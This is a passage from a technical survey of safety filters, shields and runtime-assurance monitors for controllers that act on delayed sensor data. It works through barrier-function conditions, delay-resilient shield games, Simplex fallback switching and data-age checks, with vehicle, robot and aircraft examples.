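Prediction also becomes less reliable over long delays, especially for unstable machines. The Segway falls over without continual correction, and errors in a prediction that uses fixed commands go uncorrected. With the parameters that Molnar and colleagues use, an error in the tilt and its rate can grow by about half in 0.1 seconds and about eightfold in 0.5 seconds. Halving a long delay may therefore help such a machine more than improving its sensors.

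If the designer knows a bound on the prediction error, the filter can use that bound in the measurement-robust condition from the previous section. This keeps the safe set invariant, but the general bounds can again be very conservative.

The alternative is input-to-state safety, the weaker guarantee that Bahati and colleagues used for held commands. Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, apply this to an automated truck that follows another vehicle. A wrong prediction leads the controller to a wrong command, and they treat the difference between that command and the right one as a disturbance. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible disturbance and $q = \nabla h\cdot g$ the effect of the command on $h$. The controller has to satisfy

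$$\dot{h}(x_p,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x_p)) + \sigma(h(x_p))\,\lVert q(x_p)\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is positive and grows as $h$ falls. The disturbance can reduce $\dot{h}$ by at most $\delta\lVert q\rVert$. Since $\sigma\lVert q\rVert^2 - \delta\lVert q\rVert$ is never less than $-\delta^2/(4\sigma)$, the real motion satisfies

$$\dot{h} \ \ge\ -\alpha(h) - \frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma(h)}.$$

With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the right-hand side is zero at $h = -\delta^2/(4\gamma\sigma)$, and a system that starts above this value never falls below it. The set that the system cannot leave is therefore larger than the safe set. If $\sigma$ is constant, halving the disturbance reduces the largest possible violation to a quarter.

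The truck has to keep a distance of 3 m plus the distance it travels in two seconds, and $h$ is its actual distance minus this required distance, in metres. With the parameters in the study, a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² could let the truck come about 0.5 m closer than the rule allows, and one of up to 2 m/s² about 1.6 m closer. At 10 m/s the required distance is 23 m, so the truck would still be far from a collision. The extra term adds 2 m/s² of braking at the boundary but only 0.1 m/s² when the truck has 10 m to spare.

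In the simulation, the vehicle in front braked hard to a stop, and the truck responded to commands after a 0.5-second delay. At first, the model was exact and the truck received the other vehicle's planned braking by radio. The controller came too close when it ignored the delay but kept a safe distance when it used prediction.

In the second, harder test, the truck no longer received the plan, so its predictor assumed that the other vehicle's present acceleration would continue. The truck's response also had an additional lag of 0.25 seconds that the model left out. Molnar and colleagues compared a controller that used prediction with one that used the present state and treated the whole effect of the delay as a disturbance. Both included the extra braking term. The controller without prediction fell slightly short of the required distance at times and needed large commands to keep these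 violations small. The one with prediction kept the required distance with much smaller commands, despite the errors in its assumed acceleration and modeled lag.

The result comes from a single simulated braking manoeuvre, but the reason for it is general. Treating the delay as a disturbance amounts to predicting that the state will not change during the next half second. Even a rough prediction is usually more accurate than that, and a smaller error needs less correction.

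For a learned policy, the bound $\delta$ is the weak point of this method. The truck's controller was a simple formula, in which an error of 0.1 m/s in the truck's speed changed the nominal command by less than 0.1 m/s². If a neural network receives the predicted state, a useful bound may not exist, just as $L_u$ may be unknown in the method of Bahati and colleagues. The measurement-robust condition avoids this problem.

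### When the motors have limits

Delay and actuator limits worsen each other's effects. By the time the filter without prediction brakes the vehicle, the vehicle is 7.94 m from the wall and moving at 10.6 m/s. Stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of 7.1 m/s², but the brakes provide at most 5 m/s². If the quadratic program includes the brake limit, it has no solution at the true state.

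Prediction makes the filter brake earlier, but it does not guarantee a solution either. The barrier condition may still require more braking than the limit permits. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, published in March 2026, gives a test for this conflict. Its filter controls how fast the command changes:

$$\dot{u} = \varphi(x_p,u) + v.$$

Here $\varphi$ moves the command towards the nominal controller's command, and $v$ is the filter's correction. The command is now part of the state, so a limit on it can have its own barrier function. For a car that must not accelerate or brake by more than $u_{\max}$, the barrier function is $h_u = u_{\max}^2 - u^2$. The condition on $h_u$ slows the command as it approaches the limit and keeps it from going past.

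The filter therefore places two conditions on $v$. During braking, the distance condition sets the minimum rate at which the braking must increase, and the limit condition sets the maximum. The program has a solution exactly when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The paper turns this comparison into a formula for machines with any number of inputs, so a designer can check for conflicts before the machine moves.

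The formula detects a conflict between the two conditions, but to remove it the designer has to change the barrier functions or how fast they may fall. Adjusting $\varphi$, as the paper suggests, can't make the conditions compatible. The filter can choose any $v$, and only the sum $\varphi + v$ affects the command, so $\varphi$ cancels out of the comparison.

The paper's cruise-control example shows what a suitable barrier function $h$ looks like. The car can brake at 1.96 m/s² and has to keep 3 m, plus the distance it travels in 1.8 seconds, plus the distance it needs to slow down to the speed of the vehicle in front. If it is closing in at 6 m/s, full braking makes $h$ rise at 3.5 m/s, ignoring air and rolling resistance. Without the distance for slowing down, $h$ would fall at 2.5 m/s even under full braking, and near the boundary no permitted command could satisfy the distance condition.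 The braking vehicle in the earlier sections had no such reserve for slowing down.

If the two conditions are compatible, the prediction is exact and the first delay interval is safe, the car keeps a safe distance and stays within its acceleration limit from then on. To cover prediction errors, the paper adds a margin that grows near the boundary. Both guarantees survive small errors, but with larger ones they hold only for enlarged sets. A slightly enlarged distance set may be acceptable, but an enlarged acceleration set can allow commands beyond the brake's physical limit. The brake would then do something other than what was commanded, and the filter would use the wrong command in its next prediction. The theorem also sets no limit on $v$, so the command may have to change faster than a real actuator can follow.

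In the simulation, the car started at 20 m/s, 105 m behind a vehicle travelling at a constant 14 m/s. Its target speed was 24 m/s, and its input delay was 1.2 seconds. Without prediction, the filter violated both the distance rule and the acceleration limit. With exact prediction, it satisfied both, and the car's acceleration followed the same curve as without delay, 1.2 seconds later. The vehicle in front never braked, whereas in the earlier cruise-control test it did, and exact prediction of the car's own motion was not enough. Another run, in which the filter used only half the real delay, is relevant to the problem of unknown delay.

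A learned policy would not fit easily into this design because the paper's choice of $\varphi$ contains the derivative of the nominal controller. That derivative is simple for a formula that steers towards a desired speed, but it may be very large or unavailable for a neural network that works from images. The designer could instead let the command move gradually towards the network's output, but the policy's decisions would then take effect even later.

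## Computing a filter for the worst case under delay

Margins and predictors correct the state read by a filter designed for current data. In some positions no correction helps, because the machine's possible current states require opposite commands. The small robot at the edge of a round post was in such a position once its data were more than 50 ms old. A filter that uses old data must keep the machine from entering these positions, so the designer must account for the delay when computing which states are safe.

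If the plant has finitely many states, an algorithm can compute the worst-case filter under delay exactly. In 2018, Mingshuai Chen, Martin Fränzle and three colleagues added delayed observations to the game that designers solve to compute a shield.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a row of four cells with a drop at each end. In each step it stays put or moves one cell left or right, and then a gust pushes it by at most one cell in either direction. With current observations, the robot is safe if it always ends its move in one of the two middle cells, since the gust can then carry it no farther than an end cell. It can reach a middle cell from any cell in one move, so the winning region contains all four cells.

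Now suppose each observation arrives one step late. The shield has to choose the next move using only the cell the robot occupied one step ago and the move it has made since. If the robot was in cell 2 and stayed there, the gust may have left it in cell 1, 2 or 3. In cell 1 it must move right, but in cell 3 it must stay or move left, so no move is safe in all three cells. The other combinations of cell and move lead to the same conflict or let the gust push the robot over the edge at once. No shield can therefore guarantee safety in this corridor under the delay, although every cell is safe with current observations.

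A fifth cell solves the problem. With current observations, the robot may now end its own move in cell 2, 3 or 4. With a delay of one step, the shield allows only moves that meet this condition from every cell the robot might be in:

| Last observed cell | Move since then | Possible present cells | Safe move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stay | 1, 2, 3 | Right |
| 2 | Right | 2, 3, 4 | Stay |
| 3 | Left | 1, 2, 3 | Right |
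| 3 | Right | 3, 4, 5 | Left |

Each further step of delay requires one more cell on each side, so a delay of $\delta$ steps requires $2\delta + 3$ cells.

Suppose the five-cell corridor leads into the four-cell one, and the robot can choose whether to enter. A filter could use the safe moves computed for current data and allow only those that are safe from every cell the robot might now occupy. It would let the robot enter the four-cell corridor, because every cell there is safe with current data, but once the robot was inside, the filter would find no safe move. A shield computed for the delay keeps the robot in the five-cell corridor.

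### Solving the delayed game

In the general game, the shield works from the augmented state, which consists of the last observed state and a queue of the $\delta$ actions issued since then. The solution is a function

$$\rho_\delta:\ S \times A^{\delta} \to 2^{A},$$

which gives a set of allowed actions for each combination of a state from $S$ and a queue of actions from $A$.

A shield with current data needs no memory, because the present state determines which actions are safe. Under delay, it may also need the queue. In the table above, a robot last observed in cell 3 must now move right if it has moved left since then, and left if it has moved right, so a rule that ignored the queue would fail in this five-cell corridor. In a seven-cell corridor, the robot could ignore the queue and always step towards the middle from the last observed cell.

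The delayed game is equivalent to an ordinary game on augmented states, so a designer could solve it with the ordinary method. But the number of possible action queues per state grows exponentially with the delay. At a delay of three steps, a robot with three possible actions has 27 queues per state, and one with 25 actions has 15,625.

Chen and Fränzle's group therefore solve the game for one step of delay after another. They start with the solution for current data. For a delay of $d$ steps, the algorithm takes each state $s$ and each queue $[a_1,\dots,a_d]$ and finds the set $N(s,a_1)$ of states that could follow once the oldest action $a_1$ has taken effect and the environment has responded. The next observation will be one of these states. From then on, the shield faces a delay of only $d-1$ steps with respect to its new action, and the algorithm has already solved that case. An action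 is allowed if the earlier solution permits it in all of these states:

$$\rho_d(s,[a_1,\dots,a_d]) = \bigcap_{s' \in N(s,a_1)} \rho_{d-1}(s',[a_2,\dots,a_d]).$$

If this leaves a state and queue without any action, the algorithm also forbids the earlier actions that could lead there. A state that has no safe action for any queue is uncontrollable at delay $d$. It is also uncontrollable at every longer delay, because a controller that can handle a long delay can handle a shorter one by waiting before it uses its data. The algorithm deletes these states before moving to the next delay. In the four-cell corridor, it would delete every state at a delay of one step and stop.

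The algorithm must also choose the first $\delta$ actions, because the machine has to stay safe until the first feedback arrives, as it does with a predictor.

If the algorithm finds no shield, a crash is possible but not inevitable. In the four-cell corridor, the wind cannot force the robot over the edge, because a robot that happened to choose the right move every time would survive. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) studies such games, in which neither side has a sure way to win. It shows that random choices can help the controller, and that for any rational probability there is a game the controller can win with exactly that probability. Random choices do not help a shield that must guarantee safety with certainty.

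### Delay-resilient shields

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) applied the delayed game to shields, which researchers already used widely with learning agents. Its delay-resilient shield replaces any proposed action that $\rho_\delta$ does not allow.

The shield can choose the substitute action by either of two rules. One maximises robustness, the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state. The other maximises controllability, the longest delay at which the state still has a safe action. Because the present state is uncertain, the shield averages these values over all the states the machine might be in. Averaging cannot weaken the guarantee, because the shield only compares actions that are already safe in the worst case.

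In the driving simulator CARLA, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights. The shield controlled one of them and received late observations of the other, which could brake, coast or accelerate at any time. The game used steps of 0.5 seconds, distances in multiples of 2 m up to 100 m and whole speeds up to 20 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. In a second scenario, pedestrians who could move 1 m per step stood near a crosswalk. The times to compute the shields, including the car scenario's time at zero delay from Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, his doctoral thesis, were:

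| Delay | 0 steps | 1 step (0.5 s) | 2 steps (1 s) | 3 steps (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Pedestrians | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

The designer does this computation once, before the car drives, so it adds nothing to the delay on the road, unlike the camera-based filter, which needed 220 ms for each command.

The computing time depends heavily on the coarse time step. Each step of delay after the first multiplied the computing time by about 3.5 to 3.8. With steps of 50 ms, a delay of half a second would be ten steps. At a factor of 3.5 per step, the car shield would take about twelve days to compute, and the algorithm would start with 68 billion combinations of state and queue. With steps of half a second, however, the designer has to round a delay of 71 ms, like that of the first robot arm, up to half a second.

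In the tests with another car, the shield with no delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shields braked earlier and switched on and off several times, because the worst case they were designed for often did not happen. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds and saw no collisions.

The model was also deliberately cautious, overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking, but in the pedestrian scenario the car still occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action. The reported explanation is discretisation error. A car at 1 m/s moves half a metre in one step, but the model's cells are 2 m long, so rounding can place the car in a state that is unreachable in the game. The car never violated the safety rule in these tests, but the shield's guarantee does not cover such states, and Cano Córdoba acknowledges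 that the shield's behaviour there is undefined. He expects a finer model to make the errors negligible, but a finer model has more states, and if its time steps are also shorter, the same delay spans more steps.

A second experiment measured how much the shield interferes with a task. A robot collected treasures in a grid of corridors with four dead ends while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The table gives averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps. The substituting shield uses the robustness rule. The listing shield, which Cano Córdoba added in his thesis, gives the robot a list of safe actions to choose from.

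| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, substituting shield | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions, substituting shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Treasures, listing shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions, listing shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

With the substituting shield, the robot lost 37% of its treasures under a three-step delay, and about half of this loss came with the first step. When the robot chose from a list, it chose better actions than the shield chose for it, but the shield had to restrict it more often. The controllability rule gave similar results to the robustness rule because the two usually selected the same action.

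The robot could move up to three cells while the child moved one, an advantage the designers gave it to compensate for the delay. Without this advantage, the loss would probably have been greater. The experiments also did not test an ordinary shield with delayed observations, so they measure the loss from delay-resilience but not how many collisions it prevents. The driver in CARLA was the simulator's built-in agent, modified to drive recklessly. A trained network might trigger the shield more or less often.

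### What has followed

Cano Córdoba extended the algorithm to shields that store fewer than $\delta$ actions. These shields take less computation to build, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of stored actions, but they are more cautious because they must allow for any action they did not store. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) moves from fixed steps to timed games, where the timing of each move matters. It delays actions instead of observations, without loss of generality.

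Other recent work on shielding focuses on unknown probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model with uncertain transition probabilities and computes a shield that is safe for all the probabilities the model allows. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating its shield as new data arrive. Its shield maps the state to a set of actions, with no queue. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides software that computes the risk of each action in each state and blocks actions above a risk threshold. A designer could in principle use such methods under a constant delay by adding the queue to the state, but would face the same exponential growth.

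### Shields for partly hidden states

A shield may lack the present state for reasons other than delay, such as a sensor that cannot see around a corner. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute shields for such problems. Their shield keeps a list, called the belief support, of every state that fits all the observations and actions so far. After each action, it replaces the states on the list with their possible successors and removes those that contradict the new observation. The shield allows an action only if every list that could result from it still has a winning policy.

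In the corridor with delay, this list would be the column of possible present cells. A designer can treat delay as a hidden-state problem by including the last few states in the model and letting the shield observe only the oldest. The method for delay is usually simpler, because a late observation still reveals the earlier state exactly. With a delay of one step, the uncertainty comes from at most one gust of wind, and the five-cell corridor has only 15 combinations of observed cell and move. If the robot's sensors could leave it unsure among any combination of the cells, there would be 31 possible lists. If a sensor cannot see around a corner, the uncertainty may also last for the whole run.

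The method of Carr and colleagues needs no probabilities, but its model must include every transition that can occur. Extra transitions do no harm if the shield only has to avoid bad states. If it must also keep a goal reachable, the model needs exactly the right set of transitions. A delay-resilient shield likewise needs a model that omits no possible transition, since a state missing from $N(s,a_1)$ may be the one in which the action is unsafe.

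In their experiments, learning agents that received a list of possible states without the shield still took unsafe actions, because the list describes what may already have happened but not where an action may lead. A predictor without a safety condition has the same limitation.

### Control barrier functionals

Games require a finite model. For continuous plants, control theorists have developed barrier conditions that account for the plant's recent history, but the delay is usually in the plant's physics. In metal cutting, for example, the tool runs over the surface it cut one turn earlier, so its vibration depends on how it vibrated during that turn. In traffic, each driver responds to what the other cars did a moment ago.

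Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functionals*, study plants of this kind, such as

$$\dot{x}(t) = f\big(x(t),x(t-\tau)\big) + g\big(x(t),x(t-\tau)\big)\,u(t).$$

The present value $x(t)$ does not determine what such a plant will do next. Its state, in the mathematical sense, is the whole curve of values from $t-\tau$ to $t$, written $x_t$. A functional is a function whose input is a curve, and a control barrier functional $\mathcal{H}$ assigns a number to each curve, non-negative if the curve is safe. The filter requires

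$$\dot{\mathcal{H}}(x_t,\dot{x}_t,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(\mathcal{H}(x_t)).$$

If $\mathcal{H}$ depends on the present value and one earlier value, its rate of change has one part that contains $\dot{x}(t)$, and therefore the command $u$, and another that contains $\dot{x}(t-\tau)$, which is already fixed. The condition is thus still linear in $u$, and the filter can solve the usual quadratic program. Any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the set of safe curves forward invariant.

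Take a kiln whose temperature must not rise by more than 5 degrees in ten minutes, because faster heating would crack the pottery. If the controller sets the heating rate $u$ directly, a suitable functional is $\mathcal{H} = 5 - x(t) + x(t-10)$, with time in minutes. With $\alpha(\mathcal{H}) = \mathcal{H}$, the condition becomes

$$u \ \le\ \dot{x}(t-10) + 5 - x(t) + x(t-10).$$

Suppose that ten minutes ago the kiln was at 60 degrees and warming by 0.5 degrees a minute. The filter permits warming of up to 3.5 degrees a minute if the kiln is at 62 degrees now, but only 0.6 if it is at 64.9. A thermometer with a ten-minute delay would give the same reading in both cases, so the filter could not calculate the limit.

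Control barrier functionals therefore solve a different problem from delay-resilient shields. They keep a plant safe when its past states affect its motion, but the filter must have the whole state history, including the current state $x(t)$. Kiss and colleagues point out that the command can influence $\mathcal{H}$ only if $\mathcal{H}$ depends on $x(t)$. For a delay in the command itself, they refer to predictor feedback.

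The theory can still help designers check a finished controller that works from old data. Such a controller makes the plant's motion depend on its past, as with the cart that approached a wall using old distances. Designers can use a theorem by Gábor Orosz and Aaron Ames, which Kiss and colleagues build on, to certify that such a system is safe. But they need an equation for the whole closed loop, and a safety filter for a learned policy is supposed to work without one.

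### Krasovskii certificates

Krasovskii certificates use the same idea in a form that a computer can search for. They are named after a method for proving that systems with delay are stable. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie adapted the method to safety in 2005, mainly to verify existing systems. Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems*, use it to design controllers for plants with random noise and a fixed delay of $h$ steps. Their simpler certificate is

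$$B = x_k^{\top}Px_k + \sum_{i=1}^{h} x_{k-i}^{\top}P_1x_{k-i},$$

where the matrices $P$ and $P_1$ determine how much the present and past states count. Here a large value means danger, unlike with a barrier function. $B$ must be at most $\gamma_a$ for every permitted starting history and at least $\gamma_b$ once the present state is unsafe, and the controller must keep its expected increase per step to at most $\eta$. The probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is then at least

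$$1 - \frac{\gamma_a + \eta T}{\gamma_b}.$$

With $\gamma_a = 1$, $\gamma_b = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this gives 98% for 100 steps and 89% for 1,000. An optimisation program jointly finds the certificate and a controller that stays within the motors' limits. This controller could serve as a fallback, but it does not filter another policy's commands. In other work, Akbarzadeh has studied networks that delay or lose data packets.

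Akbarzadeh and colleagues list slow sensors among the causes of delay, but their controller has the form

$$u_k = F\,x_k + F_1\,x_{k-h},$$

where $F$ and $F_1$ may themselves depend on both states. If the newest measurement is $x_{k-h}$, the controller cannot calculate the first term. It would need an estimate of $x_k$, and the certificate would have to allow for the error in that estimate.

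## Monitoring data age and switching to a fallback

A margin, a predictor or a delay-resilient shield protects a machine only while its data are no older than the designer assumed. If a camera freezes or a radio link fails, the age of the data grows without limit. A runtime assurance system can measure this age and switch to the fallback while recovery is still possible.

### The latest moment to switch

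Suppose the last measurement was $z$ and is now $a$ seconds old. Let $R(z,s)$ be the set of states the plant could be in $s$ seconds after that measurement, given every command the motors can carry out and every disturbance the designer allows for. The monitor runs once every $T$ seconds, and the fallback's first command takes effect $\sigma$ seconds after the monitor decides to switch. If the monitor leaves the policy in control now, the fallback cannot act until $T + \sigma$ seconds from now. The policy may therefore stay in control only if

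$$R(z,s) \subseteq \mathcal{S} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } a+T+\sigma,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the recoverable set. If the condition fails, the monitor switches. The previous check already covered the time until the fallback takes effect, so the machine is still recoverable at that moment.

In the braking example, suppose the last measurement put the vehicle 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where it needs 10 m to stop. In the worst case, the policy has accelerated ever since. As the calculation of the margin showed, this uses up $16s + 2.4s^2$ of the 5 m to spare, so the vehicle is certain to be recoverable only while

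$$16s + 2.4s^2 \le 5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le 0.299 \text{ seconds}.$$

The vehicle must therefore be braking before the data are 0.30 seconds old. By then it may be 11.9 m from the wall and moving at 10.9 m/s, which leaves just enough room to stop. If it began braking only when the data were 0.40 seconds old, it could hit the wall at 4.2 m/s. If the monitor runs every 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the monitor must switch to the fallback at the first check that finds data older than 0.149 seconds.

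The margin in the earlier section came from solving the same inequality for distance instead of age. A filter that relies on a margin alone needs one large enough for the oldest data it will ever use. At 10 m/s, that margin was 18.4 m for data up to one second old. If the data are normally 0.05 seconds old, a vehicle that monitors data age needs only about 0.8 m plus an allowance for the switch, because the fallback takes over when the data get older.

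The deadline depends on the last measured state. At 10 m/s, the deadline is 0.12 seconds from 12 m away and 1.08 seconds from 30 m away. A fixed timeout of 0.3 seconds would be too long in the first case and needlessly short in the second. A record of past commands can extend the deadline. If the record shows that the vehicle has kept its speed since the measurement at 15 m, the vehicle can wait until 0.50 seconds after the measurement to brake, provided the monitor also checks the command proposed for the next period.

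### Handing control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways for a Simplex monitor to test a network's command. The monitor can shrink the recoverable set by the most the state could change in one step and check whether the present state lies inside the smaller set. It can also simulate one step, or compute all the states the plant could reach in one step.

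All three tests start from the present state, which Phan and colleagues assume both controllers know in full. With old data, the first test would have to shrink the set by the largest possible change over $a+T+\sigma$ seconds. The other two would have to start from every state in $R(z,a)$ and look ahead by $T+\sigma$ seconds. Phan and colleagues note that a system can usually reconstruct hidden parts of the state from past states and actions, but call the process error-prone.

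In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, so one late message could end a robot's mission. In Neural Simplex, the monitor can return control to the network once the state is far enough from the switching boundary, or it can simulate the network for a number of steps and return control if no further switch would be necessary.

Neither test checks whether the data will stay fresh. A single new measurement after an outage could satisfy both, even if the next ten messages are lost. The switching rule would still protect the vehicle, but the vehicle might alternate between accelerating and braking. A designer can reduce this by returning control to the learned controller only after the data have been fresh for a second or more.

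Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The system simulates one step of each command the network outputs, without carrying it out, and penalizes the network if the command is unrecoverable. Phan and colleagues compared this kind of penalty with a more common method, which replaces each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trains the network on the replacement. They trained controllers for a simulated inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms, for a million steps each, and tested them from 1,000 starting states. The controllers trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties never gave one.

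That experiment used the full present state. If the monitor switches because the data are old, the network's last command may have been reasonable, and a penalty would then teach the network to avoid it. The retraining system therefore has to record why each switch happened. It also has to match each command with the state in which it would have acted, which may become known only later.

### A stored plan

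A Simplex system normally needs a verified fallback, which is hard to design for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with a check at every step. The nominal policy proposes a command, and an unverified baseline controller extends it into a plan, such as "carry out this command, then brake to a stop". A decision module simulates the plan or, if the model includes disturbances, computes all the states the machine could reach. It accepts the plan only if the machine would stay safe throughout the plan and then indefinitely while repeating the last command. Otherwise, it continues with the plan it accepted earlier.

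The system always has a safe plan because it starts with one and replaces it only with another safe plan, whatever the two controllers propose. This safety proof requires a correct decision module and an accurate model. In one case study, neural networks with imperfect collision-avoidance logic flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control, but with Black-Box Simplex all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

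Mehmood and colleagues introduced stored plans to deal with faulty controllers and slow checks, but the plans also help when measurements stop. Suppose the vehicle is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake fully. It would stop 3.4 m from the wall. If no new measurement arrives, the system continues the plan and starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, well before the 0.30-second deadline. The baseline controller could also plan to hold the new speed for 0.3 seconds before braking, which would let the vehicle continue through a short gap in the data.

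The decision module still needs a current state when it accepts a plan. If its measurement is old, it has to predict the state in which the new plan would begin. The stored plan supplies the commands for this prediction, but the module must also allow for disturbances since the measurement. Their possible effect grows as the data get older, and eventually the module may be unable to accept any new plan.

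### The time the check takes

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a Simplex system for a one-tenth-scale racing car. For each command from the nominal controller, the monitor computes every position the car could reach over a short period. It does the same for other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the positions the car could reach overlap an obstacle or the positions another car could reach, a safety controller takes over. Musau and colleagues tested the system with several kinds of controller, including learned ones, in simulation and on physical model cars.

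A reachable-set calculation suits old data well because the monitor can start it from all the possible states in $R(z,a)$ instead of one measured state. But the data keep aging while the calculation runs, so the starting region must also include the states the system could reach before the result is ready. Musau and colleagues therefore use an algorithm with real-time guarantees, which they distinguish from slower methods that lack them.

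The forecast must also cover a long enough period. At a steady 10 m/s, a half-second forecast first reaches the wall when the vehicle is 5 m away, but the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. A collision-free forecast is therefore enough only if the fallback can still keep the machine safe from every state in it. The assumption about other cars can also fail, because a car that brakes suddenly can leave its predicted set.

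### How a monitor recognises old data

Engineers use several simple checks, and each detects different faults.

| Check | A fault it detects | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat: a regular signal that a component is running | A crashed program | A running program that sends old data |
| Timeout since the last message arrived | A broken link | A message that was already old on arrival |
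| Age from the time stamp | A message held up in a queue | A wrong clock, or an old image with a new stamp |
| Plausibility check | A value outside its normal range | An old value that still looks normal |

The time stamp is the only one of these that measures age directly, so it has to stay with the data. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle that guard a coast against intruding drones. Each sensor reading has a time stamp and an expiry time. When a program interprets a reading, the result keeps the original time stamp, so that a late camera image doesn't seem new after processing. In 60 test runs with conflicting, badly timed or unauthorised evidence, the system never started a mission.

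However, when the system combined readings from different sensors, it gave the result a new time stamp instead of keeping the original time. A threat report based on a camera image about two seconds old could therefore count as valid for another ten seconds. Borghoff and colleagues suggest that a combined result should take the age of its oldest input. They postponed the correction because it would have changed all their measurements.

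They also list mismatched clocks among the faults that can silently defeat such checks. If a sensor's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of the monitor's clock, the data seem 0.2 seconds newer than they are. The braking vehicle would then have to brake at an apparent age of 0.10 seconds instead of 0.30. A plausibility check that compares data over time can help. If the motors have been running but the camera image has not changed, the image is probably old, whatever its time stamp.

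In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) show how engineers can program such checks. They adapted a language called Lola for research drones at the German Aerospace Center. An engineer writes formulas that turn streams of sensor data into new streams, and a trigger reports when a condition becomes true. For example, a formula could subtract the data's time stamp from the current time, and a trigger could report when the result exceeds a limit. Engineers can run the same formulas on flight logs and on the flight computer. Adolf and colleagues tested them on the flight computer in a ground rig. They note that such a monitor can also start emergency procedures.

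A Lola formula can refer to future values, but the monitor must then wait for those values before evaluating the formula, so a check that looks three readings ahead raises its alarm three readings late. Most of the formulas for the drones needed only a fixed amount of memory, which mattered because the monitor shared its hardware with the flight controls.

### Integrity monitoring in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which recovered the F-16 over Arizona, also monitors the systems it depends on. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes hardware and software tests that check for failures across the aircraft. If the inertial navigation system gave a wrong attitude, for example, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

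Auto GCAS's requirements forbid an automatic recovery when it detects a failure in a supporting system, whereas the switching rule for old data starts the fallback. The requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. When a trained pilot is flying, it makes sense for a system with unreliable data not to intervene. A neural network using the same data doesn't provide the protection a pilot does, so a different fallback has to be ready.

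The timing rules for Auto GCAS also limit how uncertain the data age can be. Its designers accepted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. They chose this figure after a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt it was necessary. If the data age could vary by more than 1.5 seconds without the monitor detecting it, no setting could prevent both late and unnecessary recoveries. One pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false recovery.

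*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for similar problems before a planned flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A barrier-function filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test area, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The researchers considered what would happen if each signal in the system were missing, wrong, too early or too late.

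The lead aircraft regularly sends its position to the wingman. The analysis requires that all the values in one report come from the same moment and that the wingman tolerate small delays. Both aircraft must check the values for plausibility. If the wingman becomes too uncertain about a value, or can't estimate it from earlier reports, it must follow a contingency plan. This requirement is close to the switching rule, because the uncertainty grows with the age of the report.

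The two aircraft's positions should also be measured at the same moment. According to the analysis, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when the aircraft are close. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 68 feet in 0.1 seconds, so if the wingman's position is 0.1 seconds older than the lead's, the gap can seem about 68 feet longer than it is. If both positions are 0.1 seconds old and the wingman is closing at 10 feet per second, the error is only one foot.

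If the filter fails, it sends an error signal that automatically gives control to the safety pilot. The analysis leaves the required update rate and tolerance for delay to the design phase. A designer could calculate both from the switching rule but would have to include the pilot's reaction time.

### Where to place the filter

Another way to keep the data fresh is to put the filter close to the machine. A small filter can run on the robot and read the joint sensors directly while a large model runs on a remote server. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compares this arrangement with enforcing the barrier condition on the server.

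The remote controller uses model predictive control rather than a neural network. It plans several steps ahead, repeats the calculation at every step, and uses a predictor to compensate for the delay. In the first arrangement, a local filter corrects the remote controller's command using the current state. In the second, the remote controller includes the barrier condition in its plan. The third combines the two.

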